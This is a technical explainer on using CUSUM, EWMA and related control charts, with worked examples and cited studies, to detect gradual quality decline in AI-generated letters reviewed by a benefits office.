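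The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let quality fall by *d* sigma a week, with K and H also in sigma units. The shortfall reaches K after K/d weeks. In the *n* weeks after that, the additions are roughly d, 2d, 3d and so on, which sum to about dn²/2. Setting this equal to H gives n = √(2H/d), so

weeks to signal ≈ K/d + √(2H/d).

With d = 0.1, K = 0.5 and H = 5, the CUSUM chart signals after 5 + 10 = 15 weeks. The Shewhart chart signals after 3/d, or 30 weeks.

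CUSUM takes longer to detect a slower decline, but quality has fallen less by the time it signals. If quality fell at a quarter of the speed, CUSUM would signal after 20 + 20 = 40 weeks, when the letters had lost 0.2 points instead of 0.3. The noise-free Shewhart chart would signal only after 120 weeks, because the loss must reach 0.6 however slow the decline is.

The chart also gives a rough start date for the problem, which is the first week after S was last zero. This date is often close for a sudden drop. For the slow decline in the table, it is week 6, although the decline began in week 1. An engineer looking for the cause of a slow decline should therefore look about K/d weeks before the chart's estimated start date.

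### The EWMA chart

S. W. Roberts introduced a third kind of chart in 1959. It plots an *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA), which mixes each new score with the previous average:

z(t) = λ × score(t) + (1 − λ) × z(t−1), starting with z(0) = target.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25, this week's score counts for a quarter of the average, last week's for three sixteenths, and earlier scores for progressively less. With λ = 1, only the current score counts, and the chart is a Shewhart chart. With λ near 0, the weights shrink slowly for older scores, and the chart behaves much like a CUSUM.

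An average varies less than single scores do, so its limits can be narrower. They are

target ± L × σ × √( λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ) ),

where L is usually about 3. The last factor widens the limits over the first few weeks, as more scores enter the average. For the office, with λ = 0.25 and L = 3, the lower limit is 6.85 in the first week and settles at 6.77.

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, runs an EWMA chart and a standard CUSUM on the same 16 values. The last four values are 2.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0 sigma above target. None of these four would cross a Shewhart limit, but the EWMA and CUSUM charts both signal at the sixteenth value.

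Without noise, the office's EWMA would cross its limit in week 15, the same week as the CUSUM. The average lags a steady decline by 0.06 points, but the narrower limit offsets the lag.

The formula for z(t) is the same as the one for the adapting reviewer's reference point, with λ in place of *a*. The chart compares this moving average with a fixed target, so a slow decline is visible. The adapting reviewer instead judges new letters against the moving average, which largely hides a slow decline.

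CUSUM has a small theoretical advantage over EWMA for detecting a sudden change. In *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, Srivastava and Wu found EWMA less efficient than the other two methods when false alarms are rare. Their comparison doesn't settle which is better for detecting a gradual decline.

### Gradual decline with noise

Most published tables assume a sudden change, but some researchers have calculated run lengths for steady drift in noisy data. Knoth's manual reproduces results from *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) and *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009). The middle column below matches the benefits office.

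| Chart | Drift of 0.01 sigma a week | Drift of 0.1 sigma a week | Drift of 1 sigma a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart (Aerne and colleagues) | 96 | 19.1 | 3.4 |
| Shewhart with a four-weeks-in-five rule (Aerne and colleagues) | 73 | 15.5 | 3.6 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.133, two-sided (Aerne and colleagues) | 54 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.111, one-sided (Zou and colleagues) | 59 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| CUSUM, K = 0.5, H = 5.62, one-sided (Zou and colleagues) | 62 | 14.7 | 3.8 |

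The two groups used different false-alarm rates. Aerne and colleagues' charts give a false alarm about every 465 batches counting both directions, or about every 930 in the direction of the drift. Zou and colleagues' charts monitor only one direction and give a false alarm about every 1,730 batches. Their CUSUM is therefore stricter than the office's, and would signal a little sooner with H = 5. In the last two rows, which have equal false-alarm rates, EWMA signals slightly sooner for slow drift, by less than a week at the office's rate.

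Without noise, CUSUM would detect the drift 15 weeks sooner than the office's Shewhart chart, but with noise the gain is only about four weeks. Noise sometimes pushes a weekly mean across the Shewhart limit long before true quality gets there. In week 20, for instance, true quality is 6.6, but a weekly mean has about a one-in-six chance of falling below the 6.4 limit. Adding up such chances week by week gives an average detection time of 18.4 weeks for the office's three-sigma chart, instead of 30. Noise shortens CUSUM's detection time much less. With H = 5.62, CUSUM takes 14.7 weeks on average, compared with 16 without noise.

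Charts with a memory also have less variable delays, which averages don't show. Knoth reproduces results from 10,000 simulated runs by Fahmy and Elsayed (2006) of an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1. With a drift of 0.1 sigma a batch, the chart signalled after 13.0 batches on average, and their standard error implies a standard deviation of 2.9 batches. Few offices using such a chart would wait more than about 19 weeks, while about one in seven using the three-sigma Shewhart chart would still have no signal after 24 weeks.

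The best K depends on the speed of the drift. Zou and colleagues also tried K = 0.25 and K = 0.75, adjusting H to keep the false-alarm rate the same. When the drift was 0.1 sigma a week, the chart took 15.4 weeks to detect it with the smaller K and 14.2 with the larger. At 0.01 sigma a week, it took 57 weeks with the smaller K and 69 with the larger. An office that fears a very slow decline should therefore choose a small K, which delays detection by only about a week if the decline turns out to be faster.

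Noise matters more as drift gets slower. At 0.01 sigma a week, the formula predicts that Zou and colleagues' CUSUM will take about 83 weeks to signal, but they found it took 62. The formula is accurate enough for the office's example but too pessimistic for much slower drift.

*The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a doctoral dissertation, also develops a chart designed for drift, a generalized likelihood ratio chart that detects a steady decline of unknown speed. The user sets only the control limit, and when the chart signals, it also estimates when the decline began and how fast it is. Over a wide range of speeds, it signals sooner than the similar chart for sudden shifts, provided that the decline follows a straight line. For the office, the two estimates may be more useful than a slightly earlier signal, because CUSUM tends to place the start of a slow decline too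 late.

### Charts for pass/fail reviews

Many reviews produce only a pass or a fail. The likelihood ratio also gives a CUSUM for these results, but with a different sum. This chart is called the *Bernoulli CUSUM*, after the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single yes-or-no outcome.

Suppose the office's reviewers check each letter for a wrong appeal deadline. Normally 2 percent of letters fail, and the office wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to 4 percent. A failure is twice as probable under the higher rate, and a pass is slightly less probable:

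a failure adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693

a pass adds ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021

The office updates S after every letter, again resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative. About 34 passes cancel one failure. S tends to rise once the failure rate is above 2.9 percent, so that threshold has the same role as the allowance K in the chart for scores. If the failure rate creeps up from 2 percent, S accumulates little until the rate passes 2.9 percent.

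The limit again sets the balance between false alarms and delay. With a limit of 6, the chart would give a false alarm roughly every 80,000 letters by a standard approximation, or every 15 years at 100 letters a week. If the failure rate suddenly doubled, the chart would signal after about 660 letters, or just under seven weeks.

Some letters are harder to get right than others, and a single normal failure rate doesn't account for this. In 2000, Steiner and colleagues developed a chart for surgical deaths that adjusts for how ill each patient was before the operation. Franck and colleagues generalize this chart. Their version takes a predicted probability for each item and signals when outcomes no longer match the predictions. If the prediction for each case is reasonable, such a chart could also adjust for changes in the mix of tasks.

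Turning scores into passes and fails loses information. If the office counted letters scoring below 5 each week instead of averaging the scores, its slow decline would raise the expected count from 16 in 100 to 18.4 after ten weeks. That is a rise of about 0.7 standard errors, while the average score would have fallen by one standard error. With the same K and H in standard errors, and again ignoring noise, a CUSUM of the counts would signal in week 19, compared with week 15 for the averages.

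For a rare and serious fault, however, the pass/fail chart is far better. Suppose a wrong deadline lowers a letter's score by three points. If the share of letters with a wrong deadline rises from 2 to 4 percent, the average score falls by 0.06 points, or 0.3 sigma. The office's CUSUM of average scores would take about two years to detect the change, compared with seven weeks for the chart that counts wrong deadlines.

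## Applying control charts to reviews of AI output

The pass/fail chart for wrong deadlines assumes that every letter is equally likely to fail, that letters fail independently, that the office runs only one chart, and that the reviewed letters resemble all the letters it sends. Real review work seldom meets all these conditions. Statisticians have corrections for each violated assumption, though most delay detection somewhat. This discussion still assumes, for now, that the reviewers' standard doesn't move.

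### A changing mix of cases

Suppose that 90 of every 100 letters are simple and fail 1 percent of the time, while the other 10 concern overpayments and fail 11 percent of the time. Overall, 2 percent fail. A new rule then raises the number of overpayment letters to 30 in 100. The overall failure rate doubles to 4 percent, although the AI writes each kind of letter as well as before. The office's chart would signal in about seven weeks, and an engineer would start looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

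Surgeons have the same problem, because some patients are much more likely to die than others. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, proposed scoring each outcome by how likely it was beforehand. Let *p* be the normal chance that an item fails, and suppose the office wants to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, p/(1 − p). Doubling the odds changes the chance of failure from *p* to 2p/(1 + p), so the likelihood ratios give

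a failure adds ln(2/(1 + p))

a pass subtracts ln(1 + p)

| Letter | Normal failure rate | A failure adds | A pass subtracts | Passes that cancel one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 0.683 | 0.010 | 69 |
| Overpayment | 11% | 0.589 | 0.104 | 6 |
| Any letter, on the unadjusted chart | 2% | 0.693 | 0.021 | 34 |

A failure on a simple letter raises the adjusted sum more than a failure on a hard one, because it is more surprising, and a pass on a hard letter lowers the sum more than a pass on a simple one. After the new rule, the unadjusted sum rises by about 0.8 a week on average, while the adjusted sum tends to fall by about 1.05 a week and so keeps returning to zero. For scores from 0 to 10, the office can make a similar adjustment by comparing each letter's score with the normal average for its type.

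Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British center. They used the first two years to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, which ranged from 2.5 to 86 percent. Trainee surgeons lost 2.5 percent of their patients, compared with 6.6 percent for the whole center. Unadjusted charts signalled that the trainees were doing better than their colleagues and that an experienced surgeon was doing worse. Adjusting for patients' risk removed both signals, because the trainees had easier cases and the experienced surgeon had harder ones.

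The likelihood scores also make detection faster. When the odds of death doubled, the chart signaled after an average of 215 patients. A chart that added up the differences between actual and expected deaths took 485, with the same false-alarm rate.

The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimates of *p*. The surgeons' estimates were based on 143 deaths, and the benefits office, with two failures a week, would need about 70 weeks to collect that many. The estimates should also be based on facts about the case that nobody can change later. Steiner and colleagues note that the usual surgical risk score leaves out some relevant factors, such as how difficult the arteries are to operate on, because a surgeon could exaggerate them and then seem to do better than predicted. A reviewer who labels a case "hard" after reading a bad letter would likewise make the AI seem to do better than predicted.

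### Shipman and Bristol

Statisticians have used two British medical scandals to test how early such a chart could have raised an alarm. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, unusually many babies died after heart surgery. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to the old data. The test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once a national register of heart surgery for 1991 came out. For Shipman, the date was either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and on the comparison group used to define what was normal.

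Even the earlier date is theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors at the time (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). Testing a method on a known murderer also doesn't show how many innocent doctors it would flag. Researchers at Imperial College London ran CUSUMs on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, and the charts signalled for twelve of them, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explains their high death rates. Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such charts should direct further investigation, not replace it.

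### Using the AI's own predictions

Some AI systems estimate how likely their answers are to be right, and these estimates can also be used as *p*. Franck and colleagues designed their calibration CUSUM, first released in October 2025, for predictions of this kind. If a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. The chart tests calibration using only the model's predictions and the outcomes.

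Franck and colleagues demonstrated it on an image classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals. The classifier was overconfident from the start. Their fitted correction converted a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" to a probability of about 0.66. Users therefore need to correct such scores before they start monitoring.

The benefits office needs to detect a decline in its letters, which a calibration chart can miss. If the letters got worse and the AI's confidence fell by the right amount, its predictions would stay accurate and the chart would not signal. The office should instead estimate *p* for each type of case during the setup phase and then keep it fixed. The AI's confidence is more useful for tasks such as deciding which letters to check, and a calibration chart can then show when that confidence is no longer reliable.

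### Scores that rise and fall together

The office's sigma of 0.2 is correct only if the letters' scores vary independently. But a single problem, such as a form that the AI misreads, often affects several letters. Suppose the 100 letters fall into ten groups of ten, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.05. Sigma is then 0.24, and a CUSUM with the old settings gives a false alarm about every four years instead of every 18. The office should instead estimate sigma from how much the weekly means varied during the setup phase, because that variation already includes the effect of shared problems.

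Correlation from one week to the next is harder to handle. A backlog might lower scores for a few weeks and then clear. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, explain that successive measurements become correlated when people take them faster than a process recovers from a disturbance. If one low week tends to lead to another, the deviations cancel out more slowly, and a CUSUM can reach its limit without a lasting change. With a correlation of 0.3 between neighboring weeks, the office would get a false alarm roughly every two years.

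One way to handle correlated scores is to predict each week's score from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, which should be independent. But Larsen and colleagues note that the predictions soon adapt to a new level. After a sudden drop of 0.2 points, the first error shows the full 0.2, but later errors average only 0.14 because the prediction already includes 30 percent of the drop. The other way is to chart the original scores with a higher limit. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation*, from Virginia Tech, provides design tables for this. Here the limit, H, would have to rise from 5 sigma to about 9.

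Either repair would delay the office's noise-free signal from week 15 to about week 18. Both require an estimate of the correlation, and 16 weeks of data is too little to distinguish 0.3 from zero. A longer setup phase would improve the estimate, but the letters could drift during it.

### Fifty charts at once

If the office charts 50 types of letter separately, the number of false alarms depends on the method. A three-sigma chart gives one about every 370 weeks, so 50 charts give about seven a year. A standard CUSUM that detects only falls gives one about every 931 weeks, so 50 give nearly three a year. An ordinary significance test on each type every week, at the 5 percent level, would give 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year.

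Raising H from 5 to about 8.9 sigma would return the combined false-alarm rate of all 50 CUSUMs to one every 18 years. For a type that declines by 0.1 sigma a week, the signal would then come in week 18 instead of week 15, ignoring noise. But this threshold is stricter than necessary if the office expects several types to have real problems and can check a few false alarms.

England's hospital regulator faced the same choice on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that could scan about 200,000 CUSUMs of patient deaths at a time, covering some 1,200 patient groups in 160 hospital trusts. Its designers aimed to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than prevent every false alarm. Keeping this rate below 10 percent usually meant signalling only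 when a result had about a one-in-1,000 chance of arising without a real change. The regulator adopted that threshold permanently because one that moved with the data was hard to justify to the public.

The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff first checked whether record-keeping or an unusual mix of patients could explain an alert, and in the first year they took up 42 of 85 alerts with the hospitals. In 2009–2010, about 30 percent of the alerts the regulator handled led to an improvement plan. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that had been triggering alerts since mid-2007, repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records, but an investigation found a sustained excess of deaths. If the benefits office's chart already adjusts for the mix of cases, the office should be slow to accept "we had harder cases" as the reason for an alarm.

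Separate charts also leave less data for each chart. With 100 reviews a week and 50 types of letter, each chart gets two letters a week and has a sigma of 1.4 points. If scores for every type fell by 0.02 points a week, a single type's chart would take about a year to signal, while the chart of the overall average would take about 15 weeks. The office should therefore keep the overall chart even if it adds others.

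### Reviewing the risky letters more often

Most offices prefer to review letters that can do serious harm. Suppose the benefits office sends 2,300 letters a week, of which 300 stop a payment and 2,000 are award notices. It reviews 80 stop letters and 20 notices. If the stop letters average 6.4 and the notices 7.1, the plain average of the 100 reviews is 6.54. This is too low for the office's output as a whole, because stop letters make up 80 percent of the reviews but only 13 percent of the mail.

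Reweighting corrects this. Each stop letter under review represents 300/80 = 3.75 letters, and each award notice represents 2,000/20 = 100. Weighting the scores by these numbers gives

(300 × 6.4 + 2,000 × 7.1) / 2,300 = 7.01.

The method works if the office picks letters at random within each category and records each letter's chance of being picked. If reviewers instead choose letters that look suspicious, nobody knows the right weights. Weighting also can't make up for a category that nobody reviews.

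Reweighting removes the bias but adds noise, because 20 notices now determine 87 percent of the estimate. Sigma nearly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.39 points, and the noise-free CUSUM's signal moves from week 15 to week 24.

A thinly sampled category is even harder to monitor when the fault is rare. The next table is for a hypothetical case in which the share of award notices with wrong deadlines suddenly rises from 2 to 4 percent, so the office sends 40 more faulty notices each week. The chart from the previous section needs about 660 reviews to detect this rise.

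| Award notices reviewed each week | Weeks until the chart signals | Extra wrong deadlines sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | about 260 |
| 20 | 33 | about 1,300 |
| 5 | 132 | about 5,300 |

Award notices are low-stakes in Christiano's sense, but that is reassuring only if someone detects when their average quality declines. Cutting reviews because each notice is unimportant makes a decline harder to detect. Low-stakes letters need enough reviews to detect a change while it is still easy to fix, and that number depends on both how many letters go out and how much harm each can do.

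### Looking at the data at any time

A chart's average run length already accounts for weekly checks, but adding other tests increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a manager tests every week, at the 5 percent level, whether the average since January is below 7, and acts on the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm within a year is about one in three.

*Anytime-valid* methods keep their guarantee however often people look and whenever they stop. One way to understand them is as a bet. An imaginary gambler bets against the claim that each letter has at most a 2 percent chance of a wrong deadline. A wrong deadline doubles the gambler's money, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the chance is exactly 2 percent, the expected multiplier is

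0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the gambler gains nothing on average. It follows that a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20 if the claim is true. A manager who sees $20 can therefore reject the claim at the 5 percent level on any day.

An *e-detector* extends this to a change that could begin at any time. A new gambler arrives with $1 before each letter, and the detector adds up all the gamblers' money. If nothing has changed, the expected total after *n* letters is at most *n* dollars. An office that raises an alarm when the total reaches $80,000 will therefore go at least 80,000 letters, on average, before a false alarm. This minimum is guaranteed, while the matching figure for the office's pass/fail CUSUM is approximate. The guarantee doesn't require the letters to be independent, only that each has at most a 2 percent chance of failing,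 given everything that happened before it.

This broader guarantee can slow detection, since a correctly designed CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay when its own assumptions hold. It also depends on a condition that is easy to break. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, monitored a small language model's text as it solved mathematics problems. They scored stretches of text that each shared half their content with the next, and could not prove that the condition held, so they set their alarm threshold by trial. To get alarms in about 5 percent of healthy solutions, they needed a threshold of 11.4 for one set of problems and 47.7 for a harder set.

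### Tests on language models

Xie argued in June 2026 that organizations should monitor language models in use much as factories monitor production. They would choose a score, such as how often people correct the model, estimate how that score normally behaves, and set an alarm for lasting departures from normal. An alarm could lead to an audit, a switch to a backup system or the suspension of one feature. Xie's paper contains no experiments.

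Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested such alarms on 100-turn conversations. At every turn, a model tracked something like a budget or a warehouse's stock and answered a question that had one exact answer. For each model, the questions changed in difficulty at planned points in 18 conversations and stayed at the same level in 12. The "drift" was therefore a change in the tasks, not in the model.

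When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even when the questions got no harder. This larger decline left no normal period for setting a target, so Şenol also ran the detectors on conversations in which a correct summary replaced the earlier turns.

The detectors still did badly when Şenol tuned them on GPT-4o-mini and applied them to two other models. A CUSUM of accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B, counting only alarms within 33 turns. A simpler rule, which signalled when the coherence of the model's reasoning crossed a threshold, detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also signalled in 6 and 3 of the 12 steady conversations. With Llama, it signalled in 61 percent of the conversations with a change and 50 percent of those without one, which is hardly better than chance.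 The two rules used different measures, so the result doesn't show that a simple threshold beats a CUSUM.

A later check showed that the CUSUM's design was partly responsible. It used averages over 20 turns and skipped the first 20 of those averages, so it could not signal before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol then ran a CUSUM on the individual answers, with a target set from the first 30 turns. This version caught 14 of 18 changes with Llama and 15 with Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 steady conversations. Şenol concluded that the settings did not transfer between models. Şenol also fixed a programming error that had kept another detector, ADWIN, from ever signalling, but the fix did not change any of the conclusions.

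One conversation also contains very little data. For a simple test on the average of *n* right-or-wrong answers, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection, the smallest detectable drop in accuracy is

(1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / √n,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop. Starting from 80 percent accuracy, 20 answers from one conversation can reliably reveal only a drop of 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. With six pooled, Şenol's CUSUM caught all three kinds of planned change in both models. Only two steady pools per model were available to check for false alarms, though, and one of Gemma's signalled.

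Weeks of production differ from turns of a conversation in ways that mostly help the office. Each weekly average combines 100 letters, and one letter does not normally become part of the instructions for the next. Production also has changes that Şenol's conversations lack, such as updates to the model. The low detection counts are therefore weak evidence of how a weekly chart would perform. The problem of transferring settings is more relevant, because an office that copies its limits from one AI system to another may get far more false alarms, or far fewer real ones, than it planned for.

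Studies of hospital AI cover longer periods. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews one that used 1.83 million patient records to follow models for predicting deaths in hospital. The models could remain effective for more than a year after training but gradually declined. In another, models for predicting kidney injury still ranked patients by risk about as well after nine years, but their probabilities had become inaccurate. A chart of the rankings would have missed this inaccuracy, which a calibration CUSUM is designed to detect. Neither study measured how soon a chart would have signalled the decline or how many false alarms staff would have had to investigate.

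## Fixed and rolling baselines

The office's chart has so far used a fixed baseline, the target of 7 from its setup phase. Many monitoring tools instead use a rolling baseline, recalculating the target each week from the most recent scores. Nobody then has to decide when the target is out of date, but if the letters get worse, the target falls too, much as an adapting reviewer's reference point does.

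### How far a rolling baseline lags

Suppose the baseline is the mean of the last *w* weekly scores, and quality falls by *d* every week. Last week's letters were better than this week's by d, those of the week before by 2d, and those of the oldest week in the window by wd. The baseline is above the current week by the average of these differences:

(d + 2d + ... + wd) / w = d(w + 1)/2.

With a four-week window and the office's decline of 0.1 sigma a week, the gap is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 sigma, or 0.05 points, however far quality has fallen. The reviewer who moved 40 percent of the way toward current output each week also settled at a lag of 0.05 points, because the two lags are equal whenever a = 2/(w + 1). If that reviewer's scores went into this chart, even the 0.05-point gap would disappear, because the scores would level off at 6.95 and the baseline would soon match them.

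According to the tables in *XCHART Statement*, a standard two-sided CUSUM takes 139 weeks on average to detect a constant gap of 0.25 sigma. By then the letters would have lost nearly 2.8 points, whereas a chart with a fixed baseline would signal after a loss of 0.3 points.

The 139 weeks are only a rough guide, because the published figure assumes a known target and independent scores. A rolling target adds its own noise, which raises the standard deviation of the weekly gap from 0.20 to about 0.22 points, and it makes successive gaps correlated. An unusually low week adds to the CUSUM but also lowers the baseline for the next four weeks, which reduces the CUSUM in each of those weeks by a quarter of what the low week added. The effect of a random low score therefore mostly cancels within a month, yet only random low scores could trigger this chart, because the average gap is smaller than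 the allowance K.

Negative correlation of this kind can greatly delay signals. In an example from *SPC slides 7*, a correlation of −0.5 between neighboring scores lengthened the average time to a false alarm from 200 batches to 743. The office's correlation would be weaker and spread over four weeks, so an exact figure would require a simulation. A rough calculation suggests the real wait would be more than twice the 139 weeks.

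Longer windows hide less. The next table ignores noise and uses the office's decline and its usual CUSUM settings.

| Baseline | Gap at which the chart settles | Week of signal | Quality lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 weeks | 0.25 sigma | never | no limit |
| Last 9 weeks | 0.5 sigma | never | no limit |
| Last 14 weeks | 0.75 sigma | 29 | 0.58 points |
| Last 19 weeks | 1.0 sigma | 20 | 0.40 points |
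| Last 52 weeks | 2.65 sigma | 16 | 0.32 points |
| Fixed | none, keeps growing | 15 | 0.30 points |

The sum keeps growing only if the settled gap is larger than K. With K at half a sigma, quality must fall by a sigma in less than w + 1 weeks. The office's letters lose a sigma in ten weeks, so a nine-week window just fails to detect the decline. A 52-week window looks almost as good as a fixed baseline, but it would never detect a decline a sixth as fast, which would lower quality by a full point in a little under six years.

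With a fixed baseline, drift doesn't have to exceed a minimum rate to be detected. Zou and colleagues' CUSUM detected a drift of only 0.01 sigma a week, after 62 weeks on average.

### When the old baseline no longer fits

A fixed baseline causes trouble when the office changes something on purpose. Suppose a new law requires every letter to carry a long legal notice, which makes the letters harder to read and lowers their scores by 0.3 points. The CUSUM signals after about six weeks. If the office keeps restarting it with the old target, it signals again about every six weeks, and staff may learn to ignore it. A new type of letter is also a problem, because the office has no record of how such letters normally score.

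An improvement can hide a later decline. If an update raises the letters' average score from 7 to 7.5, a chart that flags only falls below the fixed baseline of 7 correctly shows no alarm. But it also shows no alarm if the average later slips back to 7, although the letters have lost half a point.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared fixed and rolling baselines in a simulated group of AI agents. Five agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, answered 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with a different share of the answers in its memory and had to ask the other agents for the rest. At every step, the researchers reduced the group's answers to a single number that moved when the group's behavior changed.

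They then plotted this number on two Shewhart charts. The first used fixed limits calculated from steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, though nothing was wrong. The second chart recalculated its limits from the most recent 200 steps, and the number stayed mostly within those limits.

A steady number did not mean the answers were good, either. In another run, the agents kept their first answer to each question instead of updating it. Their behavior soon stopped changing, but their accuracy on the ten changing questions fell to about 20 percent, no better than chance.

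Helm and colleagues prove that once a full window has passed since a lasting shift, a rolling chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had happened. They note that a CUSUM with a rolling baseline absorbs the shift in the same way. Suppose the scores of the benefits office's letters drop overnight by one sigma. With a four-week window, the gap from the baseline is 1 sigma in the first week, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and zero after that. After subtracting K each week, the CUSUM reaches only 0.75 sigma, and it needs 5 to raise an alarm. Ignoring noise, only a drop of more than about 0.56 points would trigger one. Helm and colleagues also found that a rolling chart can miss harmful change if it is slow enough.

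Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift. They have shown this only for the rolling charts they studied. Their evidence comes from simulations with simplified agents, and they calculated the plotted number from the whole run, which a live monitor can't do.

The tradeoff is probably milder for the office's quality scores. The number in the simulation measured whether behavior had changed, but not whether it had improved or worsened. Quality is scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores being better, so a chart that has a fixed baseline and signals only falls doesn't raise an alarm when the AI improves. It can still raise one when the office changes its tasks or rules. The tradeoff applies in full to style, where a change may be neither good nor bad.

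### Learning the baseline during monitoring

Updating a baseline is also statistically reasonable, because 16 weeks of scores give only a rough target. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that limits estimated from past data can require very large samples to work as intended. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) proposes widening the limits until the chart is very likely to meet its specified false-alarm rate, though this slows detection. Another remedy is to keep adding new scores to the estimate.

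A *self-starting chart* does this from the first few scores. Quesenberry (1993), in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, studied charts that compare each score with the mean of all earlier ones. When sigma is known, the chart plots

Q(r) = √((r − 1)/r) × (score(r) − mean of the r − 1 earlier scores) / sigma,

where the square root allows for the noise in the mean. If nothing changes, these values behave like ordinary independent noise. After a sudden shift, however, new scores gradually pull the mean toward the new level, and the chart eventually looks stable again.

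Quesenberry ran 5,000 simulations of each case to see how often a CUSUM of these values would detect a one-sigma shift within 30 points. It detected the shift 97.5 percent of the time when the true mean was known in advance. When the mean had to be estimated from earlier scores, the detection rate was 29 percent with five scores, 67 percent with 20, and 92 percent with 100.

A mean of all past scores is a better baseline for detecting a steady decline than a short rolling window, because the early good weeks never drop out. If the office starts a chart with this baseline in the week the decline begins, the gap between the current score and the mean is half of the total loss and keeps growing. Without noise, a CUSUM of Q would signal in week 25, ten weeks later than with a known target.

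Updating does the most harm when bad data enter the baseline unnoticed. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated 100,000 charts in each of 16 scenarios. In some scenarios, the process occasionally shifted a little and stayed shifted until the chart signalled. If the operator could find the cause and remove all the bad samples, a continuously updated CUSUM ended up with a false alarm every 344 batches, close to the 347 for a chart built from 2,000 good samples. If the operator could remove only the sample that triggered the signal, false alarms came every 226 batches, even when the chart had started with 200 good samples.

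A more careful method adds new data only after a delay, once the recent scores look normal. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, tested such a rule, proposed by Capizzi and Masarotto. With the suggested settings and 50 scores in the baseline, more than 60 percent of Shewhart charts added shifted scores to the baseline before they signalled a half-sigma shift. Updating could still improve detection, because 50 scores gave such a poor estimate that more data helped even when some of it came from after the shift. With 500 or more scores, updating often made the charts worse, and Huberts and colleagues recommend leaving the baseline alone.

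The office's 16 weekly means are far fewer than 50, so it needs more data. If it kept its letters from the setup period, reviewers could promptly score more of them, and the office could add data without using later weeks. Four times as many scores would halve the error in the target, provided that the true average did not vary much from week to week. The target would still describe the period when the letters were good.

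### Resetting the baseline by decision

NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) tells hospital staff to recalculate a chart's limits only if a statistically significant improvement or deterioration has lasted for enough data points and they can identify a real change in the process that caused it.

The guide uses dice to show what happens otherwise. The data are 15 ordinary rolls, then 12 rolls with 20 added to each to represent a successful new treatment. The last three points come from a die numbered only 4, 5 and 6, with 10 added, to represent clearly worse results. Someone who never recalculates the limits is likely to miss this deterioration, because the last three points are still well above the original average. Someone who recalculates them from just four points after the improvement gets three false signals. The guide recommends waiting until the treatment team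 agrees that the improvement is established, then recalculating from the date the treatment began, which makes the last three points stand out.

The second question is the most useful for slow drift. When the office's letters get gradually worse, nobody can name a decision that was meant to make them worse, so the baseline stays where it is. The 2019 simulations support this rule, since updating the baseline was safe when the operator knew both what had caused a signal and when the problem had begun.

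However, the three questions would let through a bad update from the AI's vendor, because such an update is a real change with a lasting effect. The office should therefore also ask whether someone with the authority to accept the new level of quality has done so. A manager might accept a loss of 0.3 points from a legally required notice, but not the same loss from a vendor's update.

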